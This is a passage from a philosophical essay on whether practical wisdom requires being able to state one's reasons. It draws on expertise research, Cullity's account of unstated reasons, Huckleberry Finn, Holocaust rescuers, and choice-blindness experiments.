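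These experts had what Annas wanted, since they saw what unified superficially different cases and could say what it was. The study shows that expertise can include articulate principles, as one would expect in physics. Physicists learn mechanics from books that state its principles in words and symbols, and an examiner would fail a student who couldn't state them, whereas there is no comparable textbook for calming a frightened child.

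Medicine, which Annas relies on, is a harder case. Stichter (2015) cites studies in which the same doctor did very well with some kinds of cases and poorly with others, depending on which kinds she had seen before. Examiners need to watch a doctor handle some 14 to 18 cases before they can assess her reliably. In another study, cardiologists tended to suggest heart conditions even when the patient had a blood disease or an infection. Stichter thinks these findings cast doubt on the "unified grasp of its field" that Annas ascribes to experts. But a cardiologist, like the heart surgeon in Jacobson's objection, may know the principles of the whole field and still perform unevenly across it.

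### Swartwood's compromise

By 2015 Stichter was criticising the Dreyfus brothers as well as Annas. He thinks the Dreyfuses describe expert performance well but neglect how people reach it and keep it up. Experts stop following rules, but they still deliberate at times. They set themselves specific goals for practice, watch for their own mistakes and notice when a situation is unusual. Annas, in his view, makes the opposite error of treating expertise as mostly intellectual. He also suggests that many experts are not especially good teachers because they have trouble predicting what beginners will find difficult.

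His point about practice supports the other side more than he seems to notice. A violinist who wants to improve a difficult passage has to identify what is going wrong, perhaps that she plays the top note flat whenever she hurries the shift. She may do this by ear, but it is much easier if she can also put the problem into words, especially for a teacher. Many experts have probably learned to describe their faults fairly well this way, even if they can't say why their best performances succeed.

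Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, uses the same research to argue that Annas and Stichter are each half right. He models wisdom on expertise in fields such as firefighting, where decisions are complex and hard to carry out, and identifies five abilities that make up this expertise.

- *Intuitive ability* lets her see at once that tonight's call is different, and that he is in real trouble.
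- *Deliberative ability* lets her work out what to do when nothing comes to mind, or when she doubts what does.
- *Meta-cognitive ability* tells her which of these to rely on. She may know that her first reaction to him is unreliable when she is angry.
- *Self-regulative ability* helps her do what she has decided. If she can't refuse him to his face, she telephones.
- *Self-cultivation ability* lets her improve the others over the years, for example by thinking back over earlier loans and what became of them.

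Swartwood argues that wisdom will almost certainly take this form in human beings. Decisions about how to live involve too many interacting factors for anyone to reason through all of them, so people need intuition. Intuition is sometimes wrong, so they also need to know when and how to check it. In a footnote, he adds that experts have deeper and more abstract knowledge than other people and can use it to make choices. He infers that their skill includes a conscious grasp of reasons that they can put into words "to some extent".

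Swartwood's reading of the evidence is sensible, but it settles less of the dispute than he suggests. His five abilities concern how experts decide and improve, and somebody could have all of them without being able to explain a particular intuitive decision. The sister might deliberate well when she has to and still be unable to say what she heard in her brother's voice tonight. Stichter could accept this without giving up anything important. Annas could accept it too if "to some extent" covers the reasons a trainee needs. But the studies Swartwood cites in the footnote are about what experts know, and he offers no measure of how much of it they can express.

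### When to trust a judgment nobody can explain

Daniel Kahneman had spent years studying the failures of intuition when he and Gary Klein, who had long studied its successes, set out to find where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they mostly agreed. They concluded that how far to trust an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. A person's confidence is a poor guide, including when Benner's nurse says that she is never wrong. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in making decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

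Learning the regularities takes practice and feedback, preferably quick and clear. Kahneman compares driving a car with piloting a large ship in a harbour. The driver feels the effect of the steering wheel immediately, but the pilot has to wait to see what the ship will do, so piloting takes longer to learn. In some fields practice doesn't help, because the cues are not connected reliably enough with what happens next. Kahneman thinks this is true of predicting share prices.

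Parts of ethics meet these conditions fairly well. A teacher sees hundreds of fourteen-year-olds react to criticism, and often finds out within the week whether she misjudged one. This teaches her how criticism affects them, but she can't learn from a boy's rewritten essay whether she was right to care more about his confidence than about telling him the truth promptly.

Swartwood's *Can we measure practical wisdom?* gives the example of Xiong, who helps look after a relative with schizophrenia. The relative is terrified of being manipulated. He refuses his antipsychotic medicine and gets worse without it, but he is more willing to take it if Xiong tells him it is Tylenol, an ordinary painkiller. Xiong gets excellent feedback on whether the lie works, so after a year he might have a very good sense of when it will work and how to tell it. But he has had no feedback on whether he ought to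 be lying to a man with that fear, and each success makes the next lie easier to tell.

Daniel Jacobson has raised this as an objection to the skill model. Other people's approval and disapproval give us some feedback on our decisions as a whole, but it often reflects only the prejudices of those around us. If nothing better is available, he argues, wisdom may not be a skill that people can acquire. Swartwood says in a footnote that his model can avoid the objection, but he doesn't explain how. Elsewhere in the article, he partly answers it by suggesting that reflection can supply the missing feedback. People can compare a decision with others they have made, draw rough principles from them and revise whatever fits badly. Xiong, for example, would never trick his sister into taking a pill, so he could ask whether his relative's illness justifies the trick or only makes it easier.

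This gives Annas better support than any study in which experts succeeded in explaining themselves. People can learn without saying much when events will show whether a judgment was good. Otherwise, they have to learn by comparing cases and hearing other people's objections, and it is hard to do much of either without words. Xiong needs to be able to say why he thinks lying is acceptable here, so that somebody can ask him about the sister, but he doesn't need a theory to do that.

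An explanation is no substitute for feedback, though. People who pick shares can usually explain their choices at length, but according to research that Swartwood cites, simple formulas and rules of thumb usually do better than supposed experts in fields of that kind. Researchers could show this for shares only because they could eventually check the choices against share prices. No such record exists to show that a moral rule, such as never deceiving a patient, does better than Xiong, so the research doesn't show that people should follow simple moral rules wherever feedback is poor.

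An unexplained moral judgment may still be correct. But people often trust an expert's unexplained judgments because of a long record of success, and an expert can't establish that record without feedback. Joan, the school secretary, has such a record for telling which children are in danger, because the school usually finds out whether she was right. She would have no similar record for judging when a child's wish for secrecy should outweigh a parent's wish to know.

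### Whether wisdom is a skill at all

Stichter, in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, raises the problem of feedback against Swartwood. People can practise kindness or courage because each has a fairly definite aim. "Acting well, all things considered" is so broad and vague that it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether she was getting closer to it. He concludes that the virtues are skills, but that practical wisdom is instead knowledge of what is good and bad for people and of how much different things matter relative to each other.

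Stichter also argues that a skill has a fixed end, such as winning at tennis. A tennis player who stops to help at a car accident, knowing that she will miss her match, has judged well what tennis is worth, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. Swartwood had already replied to an objection of this kind by pointing out that fire commanders have several ends, including saving people, protecting property and keeping their crews safe, and sometimes have to choose between them. Stichter answers that balancing a few fixed ends is different from asking whether they are worth pursuing. An expert at deceptive advertising could balance its various aims very well without seeing, as a wise person would, that he ought to stop.

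This reply is convincing about advertising, but it limits Stichter's earlier case against Annas in a way he doesn't discuss. That case relied on comparing virtue with the skills of nurses and chess masters. If practical wisdom is not a skill, those experts are evidence about kindness and courage, but not about the part of wisdom that judges what is worth pursuing. For that part, Stichter says that people must reflect on and question their moral ideas, which he warns can serve the powerful. He does not say that they must be articulate to do this, but an advertiser who questions his trade will almost certainly have to put some of his doubts into words. Here Stichter's later view is closer to Annas's than his earlier criticism of her suggests.

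### From chess to ethics

Psychologists may not be able to settle whether practical wisdom requires the ability to articulate one's reasons by finding some wise people and asking them to explain themselves. They could do something very similar in chess, where players have Elo ratings calculated from tournament results, which let researchers find out which abilities go with winning. Swartwood (2020) reports that strong players are much better at picking the best move in a given position, while tests of memory predict strength less well. Researchers could also ask players to explain their moves and see whether the explanations improve with the ratings.

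Swartwood then imagines a game called Mess, which uses the same board and pieces. A game of Mess has no clear end, and the winner is the player whose moves form the more coherent and pleasing strategy. Everyone agrees that some strategies are better than others, but they disagree widely about which. Nobody could reliably identify the experts at Mess, so nobody could discover whether they are better than other players at stating general rules for good play. He thinks decisions about how to live are similar. There are better and worse ways to deal with Xiong's relative, but no simple standard by which a researcher could score them.

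Psychologists who try to measure wisdom usually measure what people say. In the method that Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger developed in Berlin, people think aloud about a problem, such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and trained raters score their answers. One high-scoring answer says that marriage at fifteen is usually a bad idea, but that the girl might be terminally ill or live in another culture. Swartwood objects that a clever undergraduate who had worked hard at anthropology could say this without being wise. Raters are just as likely to give a low score to a wise person who explains little. Joan, for example, would probably say that it depends on the girl, and score poorly. If a study using this method found that wise people are articulate, that would be partly because the raters judged only what people said.

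Teaching lies somewhere between chess and Mess. Swartwood describes an American study of more than 3,000 teachers in which researchers randomly assigned pupils to teachers. A measure based partly on earlier pupils' results, and partly on lesson videos and pupils' opinions, predicted how much the new pupils would learn, as measured by tests, but the scores observers gave the videos for general good practice did not. James Stigler and Kevin Miller, whom Swartwood quotes, explain this by noting that a critical remark may be exactly what one pupil needs but may crush another.

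Researchers could use such results to find out whether teachers who explain their decisions well also teach better, and the answer would be more relevant to ethics than any finding about chess. But neither test results nor the boy's rewritten essay could show whether his teacher was right to put his confidence first.

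## Responding to moral reasons one cannot state

Nobody has a system for rating people's wisdom, so philosophers who ask whether wise people can explain their actions argue mostly from single cases in which someone does the right thing but cannot say why. Such a person may not be acting for a moral reason at all, and may only happen to do what a good reason supports. If she is acting for a moral reason, it is still unclear what she would gain by being able to state it.

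Cullity begins with a scene from *Paradise Lost*. Satan has come to Eden to corrupt Eve, but her beauty and innocence leave him, for a moment, "Stupidly good". Milton means that Satan is stunned. He admires what deserves admiration and has nothing to say about it. Cullity gives him no credit for this, since Satan did nothing to bring it about, but thinks that a state can be admirable without being to anyone's credit, like a melodious voice. Satan recovers by telling himself that he came out of hate, and he goes on with his plan to corrupt Eve.

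### Four kinds of case

Cullity thinks that real people also respond to reasons they cannot state, and he sorts his examples into four kinds, one of which is recognition. People can recognise faces they can't describe, and a small child can recognise a kind of wrongdoing in the same way. If her parents scold her for breaking her brother's model out of spite, she may see, well before she has a word for spite, that scribbling on her cousin's drawing would be just as wrong.

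Predictive hunches are another kind. A scientist senses which hypothesis will be worth pursuing, a dealer suspects that a painting is forged, and a kind guest knows which remark will put everyone at ease.

Other choices have to fit a larger whole. An onlooker described J. M. W. Turner soaking a sheet with wet paint, then tearing and scratching at it until a detailed ship appeared. His reason for each scratch was what it added to that picture, but he was famously bad at explaining himself. When asked about one of his paintings of a storm at sea, he said he hoped never to be out in another storm. Cullity thinks people often choose between an old loyalty and a new opportunity in much the same way, by asking what would make sense as a continuation of the life they already have. Parents do something similar when they choose for their children.

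Finally, people love and admire others for qualities they have never listed and perhaps couldn't list. Satan's moment of goodness belongs here.

These examples are not equally relevant to practical wisdom. Admiring someone is not yet deciding what to do, and the guest's hunch is only about how to put people at ease. Choices that have to fit a whole are the most relevant, because the person making them is judging what to do all things considered. But people can see that Turner chose well by looking at his pictures, whereas a father who has moved his daughter to a new school has nothing comparable to show them.

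People who respond to a reason they cannot state may still be able to state another, because they can report how things struck them. A woman who hurries out of an old building can say that it felt unsafe. Cullity counts this as a reason to leave if her feeling is reliable. But it is reliable only because something about the building has affected her, perhaps a low creaking, and the creaking is also a reason to leave, one she cannot state. Her report that the building felt unsafe may be enough for a friend deciding whether to follow her out, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which other buildings to close.

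### Reacting to a fact and treating it as a reason

A smoke alarm reacts to smoke, which is a good reason to leave a building, but the alarm doesn't treat smoke as a reason for anything. A critic might say that the woman who hurries out likewise reacts to the creaking without treating it as a reason.

Cullity starts his reply from a kind of case that nobody would dispute. A man tells himself that his friend is ill, believes that this is a reason to visit her, and visits because of those two thoughts. Cullity keeps this three-part structure but loosens the first two parts. On his account, a person responds to a reason when she meets three conditions:

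1. *Sensitivity.* She is sensitive to the feature that provides the reason, either directly or through what others tell her. She need not describe the feature to herself.
2. *Taking there to be a reason.* Because of this sensitivity, it seems to her that there is a reason to act in a certain way. She need not say so to herself, or even believe it.
3. *Non-accidental guidance.* Her sensitivity and this impression cause her to act in that way, and not by accident.

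Cullity uses the example of an incompetent poisoner to explain why responding to a reason requires that there seem to the agent to be one. The man sees that you are ill, takes the opportunity to poison you, and by mistake gives you a drug that saves your life. Your illness is a reason to save you, and it leads him to act, but he never takes it as a reason to help.

A reason can lead to an action by accident in several ways. A nephew driving past sees an assassin threatening his uncle, takes this as a reason to save his uncle, and is so upset that he loses control of the car and runs the assassin over. Cullity rules this out by requiring that a person be ready to adjust her behaviour so that it remains the kind of action she has reason to perform. The nephew had no such readiness, since the car would have missed the assassin if he had been standing a yard to the left. The readiness must also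 be the person's own, not the work of somebody manipulating her. And the reason must still be guiding her when she acts. A husband might remember that it is his anniversary and that his wife would like a call, start thinking about the marriage, and end up phoning a divorce lawyer. The anniversary led him to pick up the phone, but it isn't his reason for doing so.

The smoke alarm fails the test because nothing seems to it to be a reason. Much therefore depends on what it is for a situation to *seem* to contain a reason, a question Cullity acknowledges he leaves unanswered. A critic who suspects that hunches are only well-trained reactions can fairly press him on it. Cullity also accepts that anyone who wants to may reserve the phrase "responding to a reason" for people who have the reason explicitly in mind. He only wants to know which kinds of sensitivity are good, and he thinks that some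 unreflective kinds are.

### Huckleberry Finn

For fifty years, philosophers have used an episode in Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* (1884) to argue about such cases. Huck, a boy running away from an abusive father, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck regards helping a slave escape as stealing from the owner. His conscience torments him until he decides to turn Jim in. He paddles off to do it and meets two men who are hunting for runaways, but he can't get the words out, and tells them the man on the raft is white. When they want to see for themselves, he makes them think the man is his father and has smallpox. Afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

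Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the episode to philosophers in 1974, thought that sympathy had overcome Huck's morality, and that sympathy was only a feeling. Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if he had acted on a mere instinct, like the human weakness for animals with big eyes. But on the reading she prefers, Huck has seen again and again on the raft that Jim talks as he does, shares his superstitions and is like him in every important way. Huck never thinks this over, but it changes how he treats Jim, and to his own surprise he even apologises to him. He is reluctant to betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person makes it right to protect him. Arpaly, who calls Huck "a good boy with imperfect knowledge", holds that people deserve moral praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it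 right, whether or not they know that those are the reasons.

Arpaly contrasts people like Huck Finn with an imaginary extremist, Ron, who wants to kill a woman called Tamara. He refrains because Tamara is Jewish, and he believes that killing fellow Jews is wrong but killing people in general is not. Ron wants to do right, acts on a principle, and does the right thing. Yet he deserves no praise, because Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes it wrong to kill her. If Arpaly is right about both cases, being able to state one's reason is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting well.

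Huck also meets Cullity's three conditions. He is sensitive to Jim's plight, and it seems to him that he has a reason to help, even if he would sincerely deny having one. When the men want to look at the raft, he stops them with the lie about smallpox. This is good evidence that he is not protecting Jim by accident and that, unlike the nephew in the car, he is ready to adjust his behaviour.

Zoë Johnson King has objected that if Huck has no idea he is doing right, he can only be doing right by accident. Richard Holton answers her in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* with the example of steering a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably, so it is no accident.

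Holton does not think that Huck is much like the cyclist, though. People notice their important decisions and like to think well of themselves, so they will usually recognize a good motive if they have one. Twain also seems to have seen Huck differently. For public readings on a tour that began in 1895, he added a line in which Huck, on his way to betray Jim, says he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck was confused and torn, not blind to his own moral reasons. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) raises a related objection, that Arpaly mistakes an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for responsiveness without reflection. Huck does believe in loyalty to friends, but he thinks that other people's property matters more.

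Arpaly replies that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant, and in a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, she gives a less dramatic example. Ted believes that drinking is immoral. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he buys her a drink anyway, because it will help her relax and talk. Ted does the right thing for the right reason while believing that it is wrong. But if someone asked why he bought the drink, he could say that Clarissa needed to talk. Huck might similarly have said "He's my friend" and thought it a poor excuse. Someone who doesn't realise that her reason is a good one may still be able to say what it is, so Arpaly's examples are less useful for this dispute than they first appear.

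Holton quotes a better example from Twain's own childhood in Missouri, a slave state. When Twain was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly. The slave died within an hour. Twain knew that the man had a right to kill his slave, and yet the killing seemed "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain". He was writing more than fifty years later and may have tidied the memory, but this is a believable account of a child who sees that an act is wrong and can't say why.

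### Good without being wise

Even if Huck acts well for a reason he cannot state, he isn't wise, because wisdom takes good judgment. On Arpaly's reading, he judges that he should send his friend back to slavery, while on Holton's, he gives up trying to judge. Either way, his action is better than his judgment. A defender of the articulacy requirement can therefore accept all of Arpaly's praise for Huck and still say that wise people can explain themselves.

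Huck's case is better evidence against the claim that a person can act for a moral reason only if he can say what it is. It may also count against requiring articulacy for virtue. A review of Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says that good people often don't clearly understand their own motives, and that virtue ethics in particular sets the bar for virtue far too high. Annas sets it higher than most, because she makes giving reasons part of virtue. But one good action doesn't make a person virtuous. Later in the novel, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous tricks on Jim, and Holton reports that some philosophers consider Huck deeply flawed, largely for that reason, though Holton himself doesn't know what to make of those chapters.

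A counterexample to the claim that wisdom requires the ability to articulate one's reasons would have to be a person who reliably judges well but cannot explain her judgments. The young Twain comes closer to this than Huck does, because he judged that the killing was wrong, but one correct judgment doesn't make a ten-year-old wise. Joan, the school secretary, comes closer still, because she has made sound decisions for years but explains them badly.

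Being able to state his reasons might also have made Huck less likely to betray Jim. He looked for an excuse not to turn Jim in and couldn't find one. If he could have said that Jim was as much a person as his owner, he would have had an answer to his conscience. Instead, Jim's freedom depended on Huck losing his nerve at the right moment, and Holton remarks that one can easily imagine the scene going the other way.

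### What articulacy adds

Cullity thinks being able to state one's reasons is valuable in four ways. One is that it lets people give the explanations they owe to those their actions affect, as the man who blocked the driveway owed one to his neighbour. Cullity explains this duty by the attitudes people take to one another. If a falling branch dents your car, you may be annoyed, but if a person dents it, you may resent him, and you will want to know why he did that to you. By offering a reason, he accepts that you are entitled to ask. He owes you a reason even if he doesn't expect it to satisfy you. Sometimes a person has to do more than state the reason. If the teacher tells the boy's father that the boy had lost heart, and the father thinks she is making excuses for laziness, she should try to put it another way.

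The duty to explain one's reasons is owed to other people and is separate from judging well. According to Cullity, someone who tries hard to explain and fails has shown no disrespect, and her effort may deserve more praise than another person's easy success. Morality therefore requires her to try, but not to be good at explaining. Wisdom is still part of the duty, because judging what to do all things considered includes judging whether one owes somebody an explanation. A wise person would notice that she owes one, but she could still explain herself badly.

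A moral vocabulary can also aid wisdom by sharpening perception. Someone who has the word "sentimental" as well as "kind" is more likely to notice that a visitor's tears at a sickbed are mostly for the visitor's own benefit. But Cullity points out that people with the right words may misapply them, and that an attentive person can learn to see such things from novels or from life without a word for each. He also doubts that theory helps very much, since someone who had mastered the theory of face recognition might be no better at recognising faces.

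The third benefit is that putting a reason into words gives people some assurance that they have one. Cullity asks what entitles you to believe you are getting something right when you cannot say what it is. Stichter concedes that people demand more explanation in ethics than in chess. He thinks they do so because ethics is more serious, they agree less about who the experts are, and there is no clear test of success. He adds that societies need explicit principles to write laws and make policy, but he counts none of this as part of knowing how to act.

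He is surely right about laws, since someone with good judgment may still draft them badly. The lack of a test of success matters more, because it affects the person judging as well as those deciding whether to trust her. The chess master knows from his results that he can rely on what he sees. The teacher has no results to show that she was right to put the boy's confidence first, so she needs some other reason to trust herself. A person can judge reliably without knowing it, so the lack of a test doesn't make articulacy a condition of judging well. But someone who has to act while sensible people object must also judge how far to trust her own impression, and this is part of practical wisdom. Of the four benefits, the check on one's convictions is therefore the most plausible part of wisdom itself.

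Cullity says that if you persistently cannot describe a reason, and other people deny that there is one, you have grounds for doubting yourself. This check can fail, as it did for Huck, who was in this position and doubted the best thing he did. Respectable people in his town could have said at once that Jim should be returned because he belonged to Miss Watson. People can also be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong about what moved them.

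How much a person should worry about being unable to state her moral reasons probably depends on which words she has had a chance to learn. Twain recalled that in his boyhood he met no criticism of slavery in the newspapers or from the preacher, so unsurprisingly he couldn't explain what was wrong with killing a slave. A well-read adult who has argued about her view with friends for a year and still can't name anything in its favour has much more reason to doubt it.

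Trusting one's heart is no safer as a general policy. Arpaly imagines a clever teacher convincing a woman called Deirdre that morality requires something she has always rightly refused to do. Deirdre still refuses, and says "screw morality". Her response is admirable, but a slaveholder who had lost an argument with an abolitionist could say the same thing. Cullity leaves open exactly when people should trust an unexplained conviction over their attempts to justify it. A wise person would have to be fairly good at judging when to do so, even if nobody can state a rule for it.

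The last benefit concerns respect. Cullity thinks that once a person understands giving reasons as a way of respecting someone, her explanations can express her respect, which makes a further valuable relationship between them possible. But Huck's apology to Jim already seems to express respect, and Huck could hardly have described it that way. Perhaps an older Huck who understood what he was doing could have offered Jim something more. That would have improved their friendship without making Huck a better judge of what to do. He would also have needed only to understand what apologies are for, which people can do without being able to explain their hardest decisions.

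### When explaining is a fault

Some explanations count against the person who gives them. Cullity's first example is modesty. Stalin had a sentence added to his own biography saying that he had never shown the slightest hint of vanity. Someone who keeps quiet about a prize because it is modest to do so risks a milder form of the same fault, since she may be trying to be a superior sort of person. Even if she isn't, Cullity thinks she falls short of modesty, because modest people don't need a motive for not boasting. As he recognises, though, her fault is that she acts for the wrong reason. A modest woman could truthfully explain her silence if asked, perhaps by saying that the conversation was about her friend's exam.

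Explaining one's reasons is also an action, and it can be annoying or self-important even if the action it explains was neither. This is a reason to explain sparingly, but it does not show that anyone would be wiser without the ability to explain.

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks not only that she is his wife, but also that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says that he has had "one thought too many". This is a serious objection to the view that good people should consult a principle before they act. But the man still has a reason, which is that she is his wife, and he can state it. Being able to defend his choice afterwards to the other person's family would not spoil the rescue either.

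Cullity also thinks that being unable to state one's reasons can sometimes be good in itself. He cites interviews with people who risked their lives to rescue Jews from the Holocaust and had remarkably little to say about why. One rescuer, Margot, told the political scientist Kristen Monroe, "It's pretty near impossible not to help." Cullity doesn't think the rescuers lacked the competence to say that other people's needs are reasons to help them, but they seemed unable to use it when asked, and he finds this admirable. They had not had to talk themselves into helping, and he takes the fact that they had so little to say as a guarantee that they were directly concerned for the people they helped.

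Other interviews suggest that rescuers could state their reasons clearly. The interviewer in Yad Vashem's *The Memory of Goodness* reports that rescuers repeatedly said, "They were victims, they needed help, they had nowhere to go." That is a complete reason, and nobody needs a principle to see its force. Another rescuer, quoted by Open Road Media, could explain that he had acted without deliberating: "The hand of compassion was faster than the calculus of reason."

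Rescuers may have seemed unable to explain themselves because "Why did you help?" can mean either "What reason was there to help?", which they could answer in a sentence, or "Why did you help when your neighbours didn't?" Midlarsky (2005) cites an estimate that only about 0.5 per cent of people under Nazi occupation took part in rescues. Yet most rescuers insist that "anyone would have done it", according to Facing History & Ourselves' *Understanding Rescue*. They were evidently wrong, but a person can know her reason for helping without knowing what made her unusual.

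*Remembering the Rescuers*, in First Things, reports that Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust and 126 people who had not rescued anyone. Monroe concluded that altruists see themselves as bound to everyone by a common humanity. If a rescuer had never thought of Monroe's theory, that does not mean she failed to give her reason for helping.

The rescuers also thought a good deal, whatever they said about their motives. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Hand of Compassion*, a review of Monroe's book of that name, Margot had an affair with a Gestapo commander to get information for the Dutch Resistance, and another rescuer, John, organised a network that took Jews to Spain and Switzerland. Eva Fogelman, in *The Rescuer Self*, adds that rescuers made the determined effort needed to discover the danger the Jews were in. Even when people act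 without hesitation and have nothing to say about it, this is at most a sign that they were not calculating, since someone who joined in persecuting his neighbours might also say that it had seemed the natural thing to do.

Cullity himself says that the rescuers' reasons were very simple, but people often need practical wisdom when reasons conflict. Irene, another of the people Monroe interviewed, was housekeeper to a German major and hid eighteen Jews in his home. If one more person had come to the door when taking in another guest might have exposed them all, "they needed help" would have been true of everyone. Irene would have had to judge whose need should come first, and if she had turned the newcomer away, she would have owed that person a better explanation than the eighteen needed from her.

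## Whether people's stated reasons report what moved them

If Irene had turned somebody away, that person would have wanted her actual reason, not one that occurred to her later because it sounded right. She might not have been able to tell the two apart. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which people readily explain their choices but seem to be wrong about what caused them. If people can explain a choice just as well when they don't know why they made it, a good explanation is only weak evidence that they do know, or that they are wise.

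### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known of these experiments. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had made any difference, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with smells, and could only guess that perhaps shoppers are used to looking at everything before they choose.

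In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

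People also reported being influenced by things that had not influenced them. The researchers gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected readers, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have strengthened the effect.

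Nisbett and Wilson infer that people explain their choices by applying a general theory about what influences people, not by observing what influenced them. Outsiders who hold the same theory give the same answers. On this view, people explain their choices correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and incorrectly otherwise.

Bibb Latané and John Darley's research on helping, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, is closer to ethics. When more people overhear what sounds like a stranger having a seizure, each is less likely to help. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of other people had affected them, and participants kept saying that it hadn't. A woman who stayed in her chair might say that the seizure hadn't sounded serious. Even if she did think so, she doesn't know that she would probably have taken it more seriously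 if she had been alone, so she can't guard against that influence next time.

These studies have well-known weaknesses. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called the review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting which influences would matter.

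They also concede that other causes may have mattered more than the one they were studying. If 10 per cent of students would have said "Tide" without a hint and 20 per cent said it with one, about half of those who said it after the hint would have said it anyway. So a student who explained that her mother used Tide may well have been right.

### What the shopper acted on

The philosopher Constantine Sandis thinks that psychologists have confused the reasons people act on with other things that influence them. In *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* (2015), he argues that people often correctly state the consideration they acted on but have little idea why it struck them as a reason.

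Suppose a shopper says she chose the pair on the right because it felt softer. Its position may have made it feel softer to her. In that case softness was her reason, and position explains why she thought she had that reason. Similarly, Othello was wrong to believe that Desdemona was unfaithful, but he could truthfully say that he was acting on that belief. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism of how researchers have interpreted the stocking experiment. It argues that they assume people are trying to introspect the causes of a decision, when people introspect the process of deciding.

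This is a good defence of the shopper, but it shows only that her report *may* be true. She may have chosen the last pair because it felt softer, or she may have stopped there for no reason and thought of softness when the interviewer asked. The experiment can't show which happened, because people would say the same thing in either case.

Sandis's distinction helps defenders of the articulacy requirement, who can say they are asking for the consideration a person acted on, not a list of causes. But a wise person needs to know about some of the causes too. Suppose a head teacher appoints the applicant who seemed most committed, but she sees applicants from her own university as more committed. She can state her reason accurately and still be a bad judge of applicants, and her explanation will not help her discover that she is.

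### Arguing for the view one has just rejected

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article may be the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no research programme had continued its work. Their own method makes people's explanations harder to defend. In their first experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women's faces from photographs, then explained the choice with the photograph in hand. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 per cent of these swaps at the time. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. Such a feature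 can hardly have been the consideration they acted on, so Sandis's defence of the shopper doesn't cover these participants.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to combat crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions underneath. They then read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings. A woman who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to read people's e-mail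 now saw the same rating next to a statement that it should be permitted.

Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues. These figures include cases in which they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of their two reversals. Three people read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and all three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of what they had first said.

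Some of the missed reversals were on matters about which people had real opinions. The missed reversals moved participants' ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given an extreme rating, but they still missed almost a third of reversals when their rating was at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

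The transcripts are especially relevant to whether explanations are evidence of wisdom. The three readers could estimate the rating in front of a participant from her explanation at least as well when her opinion had been reversed (a correlation of 0.71) as when it was genuine (0.59). They were judging only which side she took and how strongly, not whether she was sincere. Still, a listener would have had little reason to suspect that some participants had given the opposite answer moments earlier.

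A participant may not have been reporting anything about the past. She may have taken the opinion on the page to be hers and argued for it, which is reasonable when a stranger asks you to explain an answer. Her case for letting the state read e-mail may have been a good one. If so, she gave justifying reasons and was wrong only about which opinion she had held. But this makes her explanation even weaker evidence of how she judges, since she would have argued equally well for the other side.

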